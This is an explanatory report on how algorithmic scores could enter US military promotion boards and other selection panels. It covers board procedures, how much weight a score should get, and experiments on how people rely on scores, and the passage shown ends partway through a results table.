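# Algorithmic scores in promotion and selection boards: how the order and prominence of display affect human reliance

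## How selection boards work and where algorithmic scores enter

A selection board is a panel that reads candidates' files and decides, or recommends, whom to promote, admit or appoint. Armed forces, universities and employers use them. A candidate's file is everything the board may read about that person except any algorithmic score. An algorithmic score is a number, band or rank that a statistical or machine-learning model computes for a candidate. A machine-learning model finds patterns in past records and uses them to predict an outcome for new ones. An organisation that gives its board scores must decide when members see them, how prominently they appear and for which candidates, because those choices can change how much members rely on the scores.

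US military promotion boards make a good main case because the services publish their procedures in unusual detail and the boards consider many officers. One Air Force board selected 2,447 of the 3,030 officers it considered for promotion to major, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *Air Force releases field grade officer promotions* (2026). In the largest of its seven categories, it selected 1,211 of 1,578.

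### An Air Force board from start to finish

The first step is eligibility, which depends on seniority. Officers enter the promotion zone after a set time in their grade. Those whom an earlier board passed over are "above the zone", and early candidates are "below" it. Corbett (2024) explains in *Navy Promotion Decision-Making* that an officer who is passed over twice may have to leave the service.

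*Officer Promotions and Selective Continuation* (Department of the Air Force, 2024) describes the rest of the procedure. The Secretary of the Air Force appoints at least five officers, all senior in grade to the candidates. A general presides but does not vote or score. Members swear to act without prejudice or partiality, and the president reads them the Secretary's written instructions on what the service needs. Only the Secretary may address the board in person on a matter of substance. All other guidance reaches every member in writing and goes into the board's record.

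Every board member works from the same file, which contains performance evaluations, a career summary, a senior officer's promotion recommendation, any adverse findings and, if the candidate wrote one, a letter of up to ten pages. Before scoring real files, members score a set of practice records, compare results and discuss the differences. This practice is meant to give them a similar baseline, but the rules do not require identical scores.

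In live scoring, members vote by secret ballot without discussion. The scale runs in half points from 6 ("lowest in potential") to 10 ("absolutely superior"), with 7.5 as average. If two members' scores differ by 2 points or more, such as a 6 and an 8, the record has a "split". All voting members then discuss the record, but only those with split scores may change them.

Published accounts of this rule vary a little. *Legal, Moral, and Ethical Implications of Machine Learning for Personnel Management* (Gelder, Lockwood and colleagues, 2023) describes a scale of 1 to 10 and a split as a difference of more than two points. It comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the US Defense Department. A second IDA study, *Assessing the Impact of Removing Demographic Indicators from Military Selection Boards* (Eliezer, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), lists scores of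 1 to 5 as "not qualified", which probably explains the longer scale. For officers, the Air Force's own rule of 6 to 10 and 2 points is the one to rely on. Its enlisted boards have used a tighter threshold of 1.5 points, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *How well do you understand the AF enlisted evaluation board process?* Gelder and colleagues also say that splits become rarer as a board goes on, because members converge on similar criteria.

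Staff then add up each candidate's scores and rank the totals in an order of merit. Suppose a five-member board has 100 places to fill. Ninety-two records total 40.5 or more, 15 total exactly 40, and 14 total 39.5. Selecting everyone with at least 40 would take 107 places, so the selection line goes just below 40.5, leaving eight places. The "gray zone" must hold at least twice as many records as there are places left, in this case 16, so it includes all 29 records at 40 and 39.5. Members reread the Secretary's instructions and score those 29 again. These are the borderline candidates, close enough to the selection line that the board could reasonably select or reject them.

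Some other records return for a second scoring if they meet fixed criteria. These include records still in contention that contain a letter of reprimand, and records that have fallen below the line despite a "Definitely Promote" recommendation. A staff member tells the board why the record has returned and adds that there is no intent to drive a particular result. The Air Force includes this disclaimer even though the flag follows a simple rule and uses no model.

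At the end, the board votes on whether the people it selected are fully qualified for the higher rank, and it reports to the Secretary. The process typically took about two weeks as of 2011, according to *Officials offer peek into officer promotion boards* (Hanson, 2011).

### The Navy's briefer and the "crunch"

The Navy divides the records at random among the board's members. Each member studies their share alone, writes notes on the records and grades them from A (must select) to D (probably not), or "No". The members then gather in a darkened room called the tank. Corbett writes that the member who read a record briefs the others on it there while they look at screens and use a handset to vote their confidence as 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0.

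The board uses a chart of the combined scores to sort the records. Those at 90 or above generally become tentative selections, and those below 50 generally drop out. The rest go to the "crunch", in which another member reads each record and adds notes in a different colour, the board hears a second briefing, and everyone votes again. If the first reader came from outside the candidate's professional community, the second should preferably come from inside it. The rounds continue until the board has filled its places or finds nobody else who meets the standard. All members sign the result, and the list goes to the Senate for final approval.

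Gelder and colleagues see a trade-off in relying on one briefer. The briefer has read the whole record, so the board is less likely to miss a relevant detail, but the outcome may depend on the briefer's idiosyncrasies. Eliezer and colleagues add that two numbers could influence members' later judgments. Briefers often announce their own grade before the others vote, and the board sees its average score after each vote. Most Navy and Marine Corps members who spoke to the researchers liked hearing the briefer's grade and felt that they could still judge independently.

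That reassurance is weak evidence, because people are bad at noticing influences of this kind. But the case that a briefer's grade sways votes is also indirect. Corbett relies on experiments in other settings, including six by Chen and Kemp in which students and university staff rated a hypothetical applicant close to a value that the experimenters had assigned at random. None of these studies measured the effect of a briefer's grade in a real board. The practice still matters here because it means some boards already vote with someone else's number in front of them.

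The four services differ most in how much of the file each voter reads and how much the voters talk to each other. The table follows the comparison by Eliezer and colleagues, but the Air Force scale comes from that service's own rules.

| Service | Who reads the full file | Time on a file | Rating | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | Every member | A few minutes | 6 to 10, in half points | Only to settle splits |
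| Army | Every member | A few minutes | 1 to 6 | Almost none; members usually vote again instead |
| Navy | The briefer; the others see a summary | Up to 45 minutes or more for the briefer | A to D or "No", voted as 100 to 0 | Extensive |
| Marine Corps | The briefer in depth; the others can also see it | Up to 45 minutes or more for the briefer | 1 to 6 | Extensive |

### Why a few fields carry so much weight

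Board members may have only a few minutes to review each record. An enlisted panellist quoted in Air Force Times' *MSgt hopefuls face first promotion board* (2015) put the average at two or three minutes. Some enlisted members told Eliezer and colleagues that the daily load should fall, for example from 225 records to 175. In an eight-hour day, 225 records leave just over two minutes each. Another member described reading everything at first, then noticing that a thousand records remained.

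Most of the members interviewed nevertheless thought they had enough time. They said they got faster as they learned where in the file to look. Some of that speed surely comes from skill, since an experienced officer knows which assignments matter. It also means that members' judgments depend heavily on a handful of fields.

The "Definitely Promote" recommendation is the clearest example. Gelder and colleagues report that it strongly boosts the scores board members give. Each senior officer has a limited quota of these recommendations, and some evaluate too few people to get any, so members sometimes speculate about whether a candidate's superior wanted to give one but could not. Members thus already rely on a short, prominent summary of a candidate's worth while trying to work out the reasons behind it. They would probably treat a model's score the same way.

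The services have tended to remove fields that seemed too influential. The Navy removed photographs from promotion files in fiscal year 2006, restored them in 2007, removed them again in 2017 and restored them in 2019. A Defense Department order then barred photographs across the services from September 2020, and the bar was still in place when Corbett wrote in 2024. The Army removed educational credentials from the files of lower-ranking officers so that boards would not rely on them too heavily. In 2016 the Navy removed the labels that showed whether an earlier board had passed a candidate over, but it later restored them.

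Eliezer and colleagues compared promotion rates before and after the Army and Navy dropped photographs and after the Air Force dropped a minority designator in 2002. They found no significant effect on the promotion rates of minority officers. This result does not show whether board members had relied on photographs in other ways, such as to judge fitness or bearing.

Removing photographs is also an imperfect guide to handling a score. Photographs were in the file by custom, and the services could drop them without losing anything they wanted the board to weigh. A service would add a score because it wanted board members to use it, so the difficulty is giving the score some influence but not too much.

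### How admissions committees and hiring panels differ

A military board never meets its candidates, and every file contains the same kinds of document. Hiring panels usually hold interviews, where interviewers may ask different questions and follow up on different answers. The panel therefore keeps gathering evidence after it has read the file, and a score seen beforehand could affect what members ask. Admissions committees may also interview candidates. At an Ohio medical school that Corbett discusses, the 140 committee members received a sheet of advice on avoiding bias before they met each candidate.

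The armed forces also promote almost entirely from within, so their candidates have years of evaluations in a common format. An employer comparing outside applicants has no such common record, so it may be more tempted to rely on a single score.

Eliezer and colleagues drew on hiring research, but judged that its findings about standardizing interview questions are of little use to military boards, whose content is already uniform. They thought its findings about how evaluators train, rate and confer applied better.

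### What the main terms mean in a board

A captain's file might come with an algorithmic score of 0.71, a model's estimate of the chance that the captain will one day qualify for command.

Reliance is how much the algorithmic score changes a person's decision, whether or not the change is an improvement. A member who would have given the captain 7.5 but gives 8.5 after seeing the algorithmic score shows one point of reliance.

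Automation bias means accepting a system's output without enough checking, and so following its errors or missing what it left out. A board member shows it by trusting a score of 0.71 and skimming past a letter of reprimand that the score doesn't reflect. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of giving a model's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. A member shows it by ignoring the model after seeing it misjudge a fine officer, even though it predicts later performance better than the member does.

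Anchoring is the influence of an earlier value on a later judgment. If the captain's file opens with a high score, a board member may start from a high rating and lower it too little after reading a mediocre evaluation. Salience is how strongly the display draws attention to the score compared with the rest of the file. A bold number at the top of the screen is more salient than a sentence on the fourth page of an evaluation.

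When a board member's rating is close to the algorithmic score, the cause might be anchoring, automation bias or a sensible use of good information, and readers of the ballot alone cannot tell which.

### The Institute for Defense Analyses proposal

Gelder and colleagues worked through what a score might do in a promotion board by inventing one. In their fictional scenario, senior officers meet to choose captains for promotion to major. They have too many files and too little time, they overlook things, and they tire. Defense Department policy has let boards consider automated computer summaries of officers' records since 2013, and the imagined service uses that permission generously. Each member receives several measures for each candidate, some of them the output of machine learning:

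- the probability that the captain will complete a major's key assignments successfully
- the probability of qualifying for a command position years later
- the probability of staying in the service for at least five more years
- whether the captain has skills that the service expects to be short of within three years

The service in the story chose several measures to show different sides of performance. An overall score would hide that someone likely to become a commander may also be likely to resign. But several numbers take longer to read, and a hurried board member may rely on only one.

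The main concern in the scenario is fairness to unusual candidates. A forecast is based on how similar people performed in the past, so an officer with an atypical background may score badly without having performed badly. But direct evidence of potential is expensive to collect, and a board that promotes the wrong people for lack of information also does harm. Gelder and colleagues leave open how to weigh demonstrated performance against projected performance.

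They are firmer that the measures should inform board members, who keep their own judgment. In practice, though, people can give up that judgment by accepting a model's output uncritically. They write that the salience of the measures will likely affect how much members rely on them. To limit this, the board could receive the measures late in the review, after members have read the other materials, or only for some candidates, such as borderline ones. Members would also need a short briefing on what each measure means, what data it uses and where it is likely to fail.

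Gelder and colleagues ran no experiment on display. They wrote that it "may be worth evaluating different options", and their two suggestions are examples of such options.

An Air Force board could follow both suggestions by introducing scores when the gray zone forms. By then, every member has read and scored every file alone, and only borderline records remain undecided, so the scores would arrive late and apply only to those records. A Navy board has no equally suitable point. Its crunch also comes late and concerns marginal candidates, but most voters have seen only a summary of the record and have already heard a colleague argue for a grade. For them, "after reviewing the other materials" would mean after hearing a briefing.

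Another part of the study raises a possible problem with reserving scores for borderline candidates. Gelder and colleagues imagine a separate model that the board never sees. After the board finishes, the Secretary's staff would compare its list with the model's projections and investigate large differences. They caution that the model would probably identify clear selections and clear rejections but be less reliable for people in the middle. It would predict the board's decisions, whereas the measures on members' screens would predict later careers, so those measures may not have the same weakness. If they do, the board would be consulting scores for the candidates on whom they are least useful. A service could check this on past cohorts before showing a score to anyone.

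Auditing with the hidden model won't reveal a mistake that both models have learned, because their outputs will agree.

### What the services have said since

Gelder and colleagues noted in April 2023 that no military branch used machine-learning measures of this kind in promotions. Their research had ended in May 2022, and the situation has since changed.

The Marine Corps' Digital Board Room 2.0, which Corbett described in 2024, may come closest to showing board members an algorithmic score on their own screens. It highlights in yellow the attributes that the board's instructions single out, such as a tour as a recruiter. It also shows how a candidate ranks among peers on a given skill. In one example, a rifle score of 319, against an average of about 312, appears as the 63rd percentile. A percentile on one measured skill involves no prediction, so it is not an algorithmic score. The service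 still decides, through the display, which facts board members will notice first.

Other algorithms run before the board meets or outside it. In autumn 2025 the Army announced that it was introducing AI to screen out uncompetitive files (Task & Purpose; MeriTalk). That same autumn, *Improving the Personnel Records Scoring System* (Hyde, Lim and colleagues, 2025) extended a prototype for assessing Air Force careers. In late April 2026 Navy officials said they were expanding a pilot that recommends sailors' next jobs, though it deals with assignments rather than promotion.

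On 8 May 2026, David Wolfe, the Air Force's most senior enlisted leader, told a Military Officers Association of America event that the service was experimenting with automating parts of the officer promotion process. *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (Military Times, 2026), the original report, lists "promotion board screening and ranking" among the new uses. Wolfe described the work more modestly, saying the service was "not letting AI pick" officers but automating background processes so that a human reader would find the material "easy to see, easy to discern".

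According to *CMSAF*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the experiments examine how the service has run promotion boards and chosen people for awards in the past. This suggests that they use old cases, although Wolfe did not rule out a trial in a live board.

A tool that ranks candidates, or makes some facts easier to see than others, can change a board's choices even when humans cast every vote, so the assurance that AI will not pick does not rule out its influence. Neither outlet reported whether members would see a score, a ranking or only a better-organized file.

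## Deciding what part the score should play

An organisation can give an algorithmic score one of four roles. It can withhold the score from the board. It can show members the score as one input among many, which is roughly what Gelder and colleagues proposed. It can make the score a default that the board follows unless members record a reason not to. Or it can give the score a fixed share of each candidate's total, whatever members think of it.

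The Air Force has long used formulas in promoting enlisted airmen. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Subtle Art of Evaluation* describes a system in which points mainly determined promotion in the middle grades, while promotion to the two highest grades depended on both points and a board's review of each airman's records. The choice between these arrangements depends first on what the score predicts.

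### Past decisions or later performance

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, built the Personnel Records Scoring System (PReSS) to extract information from Air Force performance reports. *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Improve Air Force Talent Management?* (Schulker, Lim and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype built from a large sample of written performance narratives and labels showing which ones described the best performers. The labels came from past boards. According to *How the U.S. Air Force Can Incorporate New Data Technologies* (Schulker, Walsh and colleagues, 2022), the researchers took records that boards had already considered for promotion to lieutenant colonel or colonel, turned each report into a list of the words it contained, and fitted a model that separated the officers the boards had promoted from the others.

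This works because Air Force evaluators reserve certain phrases for their best people, and the model picked out phrases that any senior officer would recognise. In an interview for Federal News Network's *Air Force finds algorithm can help predict an officer's future performance*, RAND's David Schulker gave the example of "joint", as in a recommendation for the Joint Staff. He described the goal as a model that could score a record the way a human judge might. Despite the article's headline, the model predicts how a board would judge an officer's file, and its accuracy at that task is no direct evidence of how the officer will do in the next job.

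Later versions have better inputs but still predict career milestones such as promotion. In *The Personnel Records Scoring System*, Schulker, Williams and colleagues (2024) also predicted the scores of a board that selects officers for professional education. Simple linear models that register only whether key terms are present did about as well as deep learning. With these models, people can see which terms raised or lowered a score. Hyde and colleagues then added administrative data and extended the tool to senior enlisted airmen. Text or administrative data alone could predict career outcomes, but the best models combined them.

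RAND calls the accuracy high, and a smaller project shows what that can mean in numbers. In *Deep Neural Networks*, Newton and Masaitis tried to reproduce the 2020 scores of an Air Force special operations board that picks candidates for squadron command. About 15 colonels and generals score each record from 6 to 10, and the command ranks the averages. Newton and Masaitis trained a neural network on 75 fields of career data, such as schools, aircraft and early promotion, and used none of the text in performance reports. They tested it on 83 records they had held back. The network's scores differed from the board's by 0.145 points on average, and its selections matched the board's for 78 of the 83 officers. The board selected the other five, but the network would have left them out.

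That is 94 percent agreement, but it is less reassuring for borderline candidates. The network's selection line was 8.182 and its largest error was 0.666 points, so all five of those officers must have had board scores below 8.85. The board's own line was 8.230, which puts the disagreements within about 0.6 points of it, where a board would most want help.

The network also reproduced patterns that may have little to do with merit. Officers commissioned through the Air National Guard and those from the AC-130 gunship community tended to score lower. Newton and Masaitis say such factors don't necessarily indicate performance. They recommend the model partly as a way to detect a board's biases, but say it doesn't remove them.

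A model that imitates past boards can still be useful. A formula fitted to an expert's past judgments tends to predict outcomes better than the expert does, according to Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*. The formula avoids the expert's inconsistency by applying the same weights in every case. A model of past boards might therefore help a tired member on the fourth day of reading. It would probably improve less on the average judgment of 15 members, because averaging already removes much of the inconsistency.

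### Why later performance is harder to predict

A model trained on later performance would come closer to what a board wants to know, but its builders must first define performance as a measurable outcome, not just as being a "good worker". *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) argues that the choice of outcome, or of the weights that combine several outcomes into one index, is critical to who gets hired. For officers, some of the obvious data don't exist yet. *Machine Learning-Enabled Recommendations for the Air Force Officer Assignment System* (Calkins, Graham and colleagues, 2024) urged the Air Force to start collecting ratings of units' satisfaction with the officers they receive.

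Even with better records, a service can observe how someone performs as a colonel only if it made that person a colonel. Schulker and colleagues describe the same problem with the minimum aptitude scores that the Air Force sets for demanding specialties. Among recruits who cleared the minimum, the relationship between test score and success may be weak or even negative, although the test would still separate good prospects from bad ones in the full pool. They propose varying the minimum occasionally and observing the results, which would be much harder to do with promotions to colonel.

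Promotion also cannot simply be used as a measure of performance. Army Times' *The Army might be going about enlisted promotions all wrong* (2018) reported on a RAND study in which more soldiers left early from units under fast-promoted leaders. The study linked this to those leaders having less experience. This is a correlation, and other differences between the units could explain some of it. But a model trained on promotion decisions would count the same leaders as successes.

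RAND's recommendations for using its models are fairly cautious. The 2021 report listed policy analysis, support for the teams that guide officers' careers, professional development and help with competitive selection as possible uses. According to the report, concerns about fairness, privacy and explanation are greatest where the output would alter someone's career. *Leveraging Machine Learning to Improve Human Resource Management* (Schulker, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) advises the Air Force to settle its objective before choosing a form of decision support, to prioritise tools that summarise narrative records, and to increase a model's influence gradually. One summarising tool would highlight the statements in a record that count most for and against the officer.

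A model of past boards is well suited to summarizing, because a member can read the sentence it highlights and disagree with it. Hyde and colleagues also propose PReSS as an "objective benchmark" for comparing raters' actual decisions. That use is more doubtful, because a rater who differs greatly from the model has departed from past practice, which could be a mistake or an improvement.

### The case for a formula

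Psychologists distinguish holistic combination, in which a person weighs the information in their head, from mechanical combination, in which a rule gives each piece an explicit weight. The simplest rule in Neumann et al. (2021) gives equal weight to a test score, a grade and an interview rating, then adds them up. The interview rating is a human judgment, so a formula needn't exclude people. An Air Force board already uses both methods, since members rate files holistically and staff add up the ratings.

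Kuncel and colleagues published the main comparison of experts and formulas in selection decisions in 2013. They collected 17 studies, with 25 samples, in which both predicted the same outcome. The experts always had all the information the formula used, and in many cases they had more. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

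| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The gap for job performance is large. Kuncel and colleagues calculate that when about 30 percent of candidates are accepted, holistic combination would lose about a quarter of the selection system's improvement to the rate of acceptable hires. They attribute the loss to experts who give too much attention to salient facts and weight the same fact differently from one candidate to the next. The earlier research they review found little or no insight in those departures that would make up for the inconsistency.

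The row on advancement is the closest match for promotion boards, and it shows a gap of only 0.06. Advancement is also a flawed test of merit, since it depends on what later managers and boards decide. A formula fitted to one group of candidates usually predicts less well for the next. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared on two of the five outcomes. Human judgment never beat the formula on average, but it did in some individual samples. In a 1964 sample of 38 students, faculty ratings correlated 0.74 with achievement, against 0.54 for the formula.

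Kuncel and colleagues reject the objection, common among defenders of judgment, that formulas go stale as jobs change. They argue that the basic dimensions of managers' jobs have stayed stable for decades, and that a weighted sum keeps most of its predictive power unless some weight changes sign. If a job has changed, experts can change the weights and let the formula apply them. They suggest that organisations with too few past cases to fit a formula take the weights from published research or ask several experts to set them.

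These replies are convincing for formulas that combine a few well-understood measures, but less convincing for a model with thousands of word counts. If evaluators stop using a favourite phrase, or learn which phrases raise the score, the model's inputs change meaning. Someone would then have to retrain the model on newer decisions, because an expert couldn't fix the problem by adjusting one weight.

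### What happened when managers overruled a test

The 2013 review mostly compared formulas with experts. In practice, managers usually see a score and may overrule it. Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied this in *Discretion in Hiring* (2015) at 15 firms that recruited for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm fitted to earlier workers' performance then labelled each applicant green, yellow or red. Firms encouraged their hiring managers to consider the colour but did not require them to follow it.

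The firms adopted the test at different times in different locations, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25 percent longer. That mattered to these employers because the median worker left after 99 days and had spent the first weeks in paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, cases where a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. They divided each manager's count by the largest number the applicant pool allowed, and the resulting exception rate averaged 22 percent. Managers with higher rates made worse hires. Workers hired by a manager one standard deviation above the average rate stayed for 6 to 7 percent less time. If managers overruled the test mainly because they had noticed something useful in an interview,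 those who did so more often should have made better hires.

Such managers might have faced weaker green applicants, so the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed roughly 14 percent longer than the red hired first, and yellows roughly 12 percent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4 percent longer, but that estimate is too noisy to be strong evidence. The researchers also checked whether managers were accepting shorter tenure to get more productive workers, and found no sign of it in the six firms with data on output per hour.

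The authors acknowledge that they could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The main results held when the authors restricted the analysis to pools with at least as many greens as vacancies, where this is less likely, so such cases probably don't explain the pattern.

This finding may not apply as well to a promotion board. The jobs were simple and individual, the hiring managers generally didn't supervise the people they chose, and one person's bias could decide a case. Hoffman and colleagues warn that private judgment may be more useful in skilled work. They cite a study by Li and Agha in which reviewers' opinions of scientific proposals contained information about quality that CVs and other metrics missed. The hiring test also predicted workers' later performance, so an organisation can't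 cite its success as a reason to defer to a model of past board decisions.

### What judgment can add

The best argument for human judgment is that readers sometimes know things the data leave out. An officer's letter to the board may explain a bad year, or a member may know that an evaluator rarely praises anyone. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that no algorithm can make up for information it never receives. It also asks whether human judgment can improve on the best algorithm an organisation could realistically use, which matters more to the organisation than the usual question of whether people or algorithms are more accurate on average.

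But experts in the 2013 review often had extra information and still predicted less well. Having a relevant fact doesn't ensure that someone gives it the right weight. A board can guard against this by asking members who depart from a score to name the fact it misses. Another member can check a reason like "The score predates the officer's last two evaluations," whereas "This one feels like a commander" could be insight or the bias that makes exceptions less accurate.

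Another argument is that no single number can cover everything a service wants. A promotion list may need cyber specialists, future commanders and people likely to stay. The value of one more pilot also depends on how many pilots are already on the list, which a score for each candidate can't capture. But board members also trade these goals off against each other, usually without saying how. Cabreros, Snoke and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense*, favour machine learning as an aid to personnel decisions partly because an organisation can audit an algorithm and constrain it to meet stated goals. A member's reasons for voting 8.5 are much harder to audit. The limits of a single score are therefore a reason to leave the final composition of a list to people, but not to let each member privately redefine merit.

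Unusual careers give a more specific reason for caution. Newton and Masaitis dropped special tactics officers from their model because including them made its errors larger. These officers belong to a small community and take leadership posts at different points in their careers than aviators do, so aviators' records were a poor guide to their scores. A board could reasonably withhold scores for a group like this until the organisation has enough cases to test the scores. But it shouldn't assume that its own members judge the group well, because most of them also learned what a good career looks like from the common pattern.

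Gelder and colleagues left open how to balance demonstrated and projected performance, which is partly a question of fairness. An officer can contest a bad evaluation but can do little about a forecast. But Air Force members already rate "potential", and every promotion involves a prediction of how someone will do at a higher grade, so a model's forecast makes an existing practice more explicit. The organisation still has to decide whether a candidate may lose a place because of facts that predict performance but involve no achievement or failing of their own, such as the source of a commission. It should decide this before it trains the model, because the model's accuracy can't settle the question.

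Sometimes the best choice is to show no score at all. CNA (2024), a research organisation that serves the Navy and Marine Corps, recommended that the Marine Corps stop using the "relative value" of fitness reports, a number that Marine boards already see. It is supposed to show where a report falls among all those its senior evaluator has written. CNA found that few people understand the calculation, that the values are unreliable and that they hide important information from boards. The number involves no machine learning, but a badly built algorithmic score could mislead a board in the same way.

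### How much weight one reader should give the score

Suppose that an organisation has a score worth using. How far should a member move towards it? Assume that the reader's rating equals the candidate's true merit plus some error, and that the score, converted to the same scale, equals true merit plus another error. Both errors average zero, and they are independent, so knowing one is no help in guessing the other. The reader gives weight *w* to the score and 1 − *w* to their own rating. If the standard deviations of the errors are *r* for the reader and *s* for the score, the variance of the combined error is

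*w*²*s*² + (1 − *w*)²*r*²

This is smallest when

*w* = *r*² / (*r*² + *s*²)

The best weight on the score is thus the reader's error variance divided by the sum of the reader's and the score's error variances. With standard deviations of 1.0 for the reader and 0.8 for the score, the weight is 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.64), or 0.61. A member who first gave a captain 7.5 and then saw a score equivalent to 8.5 should move to 8.11, which rounds to 8.0 on the Air Force's half-point scale. Researchers use the term "weight of advice" for the fraction of the distance from a first estimate to the advice that a person moves, so the ideal here is 0.61.

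The combined rating has an error of 0.62, compared with 0.8 for the score alone and 1.0 for a reader who ignores the score. The weights don't have to be very exact, since equal weights give an error of 0.64. This helps explain why simple formulas do so well.

The assumption that the reader and the model judge independently is shaky, because they usually work from the same file. If the file misleads one, it may mislead both. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, interviewed 19 promotion board members, who said that performance reports gave them enough information. Some of the 31 officers it interviewed said that misused or overused narrative can hide where an officer needs to improve. A member who reads an inflated report and a model that counts its superlatives will both rate the officer too highly. Their agreement then looks like confirmation, even though both ratings rely on the same evaluator's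 prose.

If *c* is the covariance of the two errors (their correlation times *r* times *s*), the best weight becomes

*w* = (*r*² − *c*) / (*r*² + *s*² − 2*c*)

The next table keeps the errors at 1.0 and 0.8 and changes only the correlation between them. The last column swaps the two errors, so the reader is more accurate than the score.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the score | Error of the combined rating | Best weight on the score if the reader is more accurate |
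|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 |

As the reader and the score share more of their error, more weight should go to whichever is more accurate, and the other adds less. At a correlation of 0.8, the less accurate source adds nothing. Overlap is therefore a reason to discount the score only if the reader is the better judge. If the score is more accurate and the reader has no separate information, the reader's judgment should be given less weight.

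Training a score on past board decisions tends to increase this overlap. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) argues that a firm choosing between two equally accurate screening algorithms should take the one whose scores correlate less with its hiring managers' assessments, because it gives them more new information. Training a model directly on the managers' ratings maximises that correlation. PReSS was built on past boards' decisions, so the same reasoning suggests that its scores would add less to a board's judgment than equally accurate scores trained to predict something else.

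A shared bias is even worse, because the formula assumes that errors average zero. If the reader and the score both rate officers from one commissioning source half a point too low, any weighting of the two will also rate them half a point too low.

Organisations could also go wrong by putting the wrong accuracy figure into the formula. Newton and Masaitis's average error of 0.145 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.18 if the errors are roughly bell-shaped. Set against a reader's error of 1.0, that would imply a weight of 0.97 on the score. But 0.145 measures distance from the board's own average, and the formula needs distance from true merit. The right figure can only come from later outcomes, with all the gaps described earlier. Most organisations will therefore have a rough range for the weight and no precise value. (A panel's average contains less random error than one member's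 rating, so the weight for a whole board is a separate calculation.)

### Turning a role into an instruction

The score's role is easiest to write down if it is a fixed component of the total. An Air Force board with five voting members could convert the score to the 6-to-10 scale and add it as a sixth ballot. Its nominal weight would be one-sixth, but its real weight would also depend on how widely the scores vary. If members' ratings range from 6.5 to 9.5 but nearly all the scores fall between 7.5 and 8, the sixth ballot will rarely change anyone's rank. RAND's *The Weighted Airman Promotion System* found a related fault in the enlisted points formula. Because the Air Force did not standardise test scores, testing counted for more in some specialties than in others, and airmen's control over their own promotion varied by specialty for no good reason. A board that fixes a weight should first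 rescale the components so that they have the same spread.

Giving the score a vote is suitable when it predicts later performance, has passed tests on past cohorts and covers candidates with similar careers. The case is much weaker for a score that models past boards' decisions, because earlier members' preferences would then count alongside those of current members.

A default leaves room for facts that the model lacks, but Hoffman and colleagues' results give some reason to make exceptions harder. The researchers suggest limiting managers' discretion, especially for those who overrule the test most often, but caution that this could demoralise managers and would hurt those who do have valuable private information. Requiring written reasons for exceptions also lets the organisation find out later which kinds were justified. But only members who disagree with the score have to write anything,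 and with two or three minutes for each file, some will follow the score to save time. Task & Purpose reports that people will be able to override the computer at each step of the Army's screening of enlisted files, which makes the score close to a default. How free they feel to do so will depend partly on how much work an override takes, and may also matter in law.

"One input among many" is the hardest of the four to carry out, although it sounds the safest. A member who has given 7.5 and sees a score equivalent to 8.5 could stay at 7.5, move to 8 or adopt 8.5, and could defend any of these as having considered the score. Members may respond differently from one another, and the same member may respond differently from one day to the next. This brings back the inconsistency that makes holistic judgment inaccurate. The organisation also could not tell afterwards whether its members had relied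 on the score too much or too little, because it never said how much they should rely on it.

One remedy is to state how much weight the score should get, even roughly, such as "move about a third of the way towards the score unless you can name something it misses". The other is to set a rule for large differences between a member's rating and the score. The Air Force could extend its split rule so that a member whose rating is 2 or more points from the score rereads the file, then keeps or changes the rating and records why in a sentence. If the difference is smaller, the score would have no effect. Schulker described something like this in the Federal News Network interview, where software would be used to flag a good record that people may have overlooked.

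A rule for handling disagreement with the score needs less evidence than a weight does, because the score is used only to decide when someone should reread the file. The rule is therefore better for a model of past boards' decisions, or for any score whose accuracy against later performance is still unknown. If the organisation has stated neither a weight nor such a rule, members who are told that the score is "one input among many" still don't know how to use it.

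## What experiments show about recruiters and admissions officers who see a score

How much weight a score should get depends on its accuracy, but board members may follow a bad score or ignore a good one, whatever role the organisation has given it. The closest evidence comes from experiments with recruiters and one large trial in university admissions. Recruiters often followed bad recommendations. The admissions trial addressed a narrower question and found that officers made nearly the same decisions whichever of two scores they saw.

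### When the candidates are equally good

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, analysed how 528 US adults who were not professional recruiters screened résumés online for 16 occupations. Each set had five candidates: two White men, two Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and one clearly unqualified man. The researchers matched the four qualified candidates on the quality of their work histories. Participants had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to pick two men from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got two places.

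Participants first chose without recommendations. They then saw three sets with simulated AI recommendations, which were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderately biased recommendations either copied or reversed the racial skew the researchers had measured in three language models. The severely biased recommendations included both men from one group and neither from the other. The table shows how often White candidates got two of the three places.

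| Recommendations | Rate at which the tool favoured White candidates | Participants, high-status jobs | Participants, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | about 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | about 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% | 85% |
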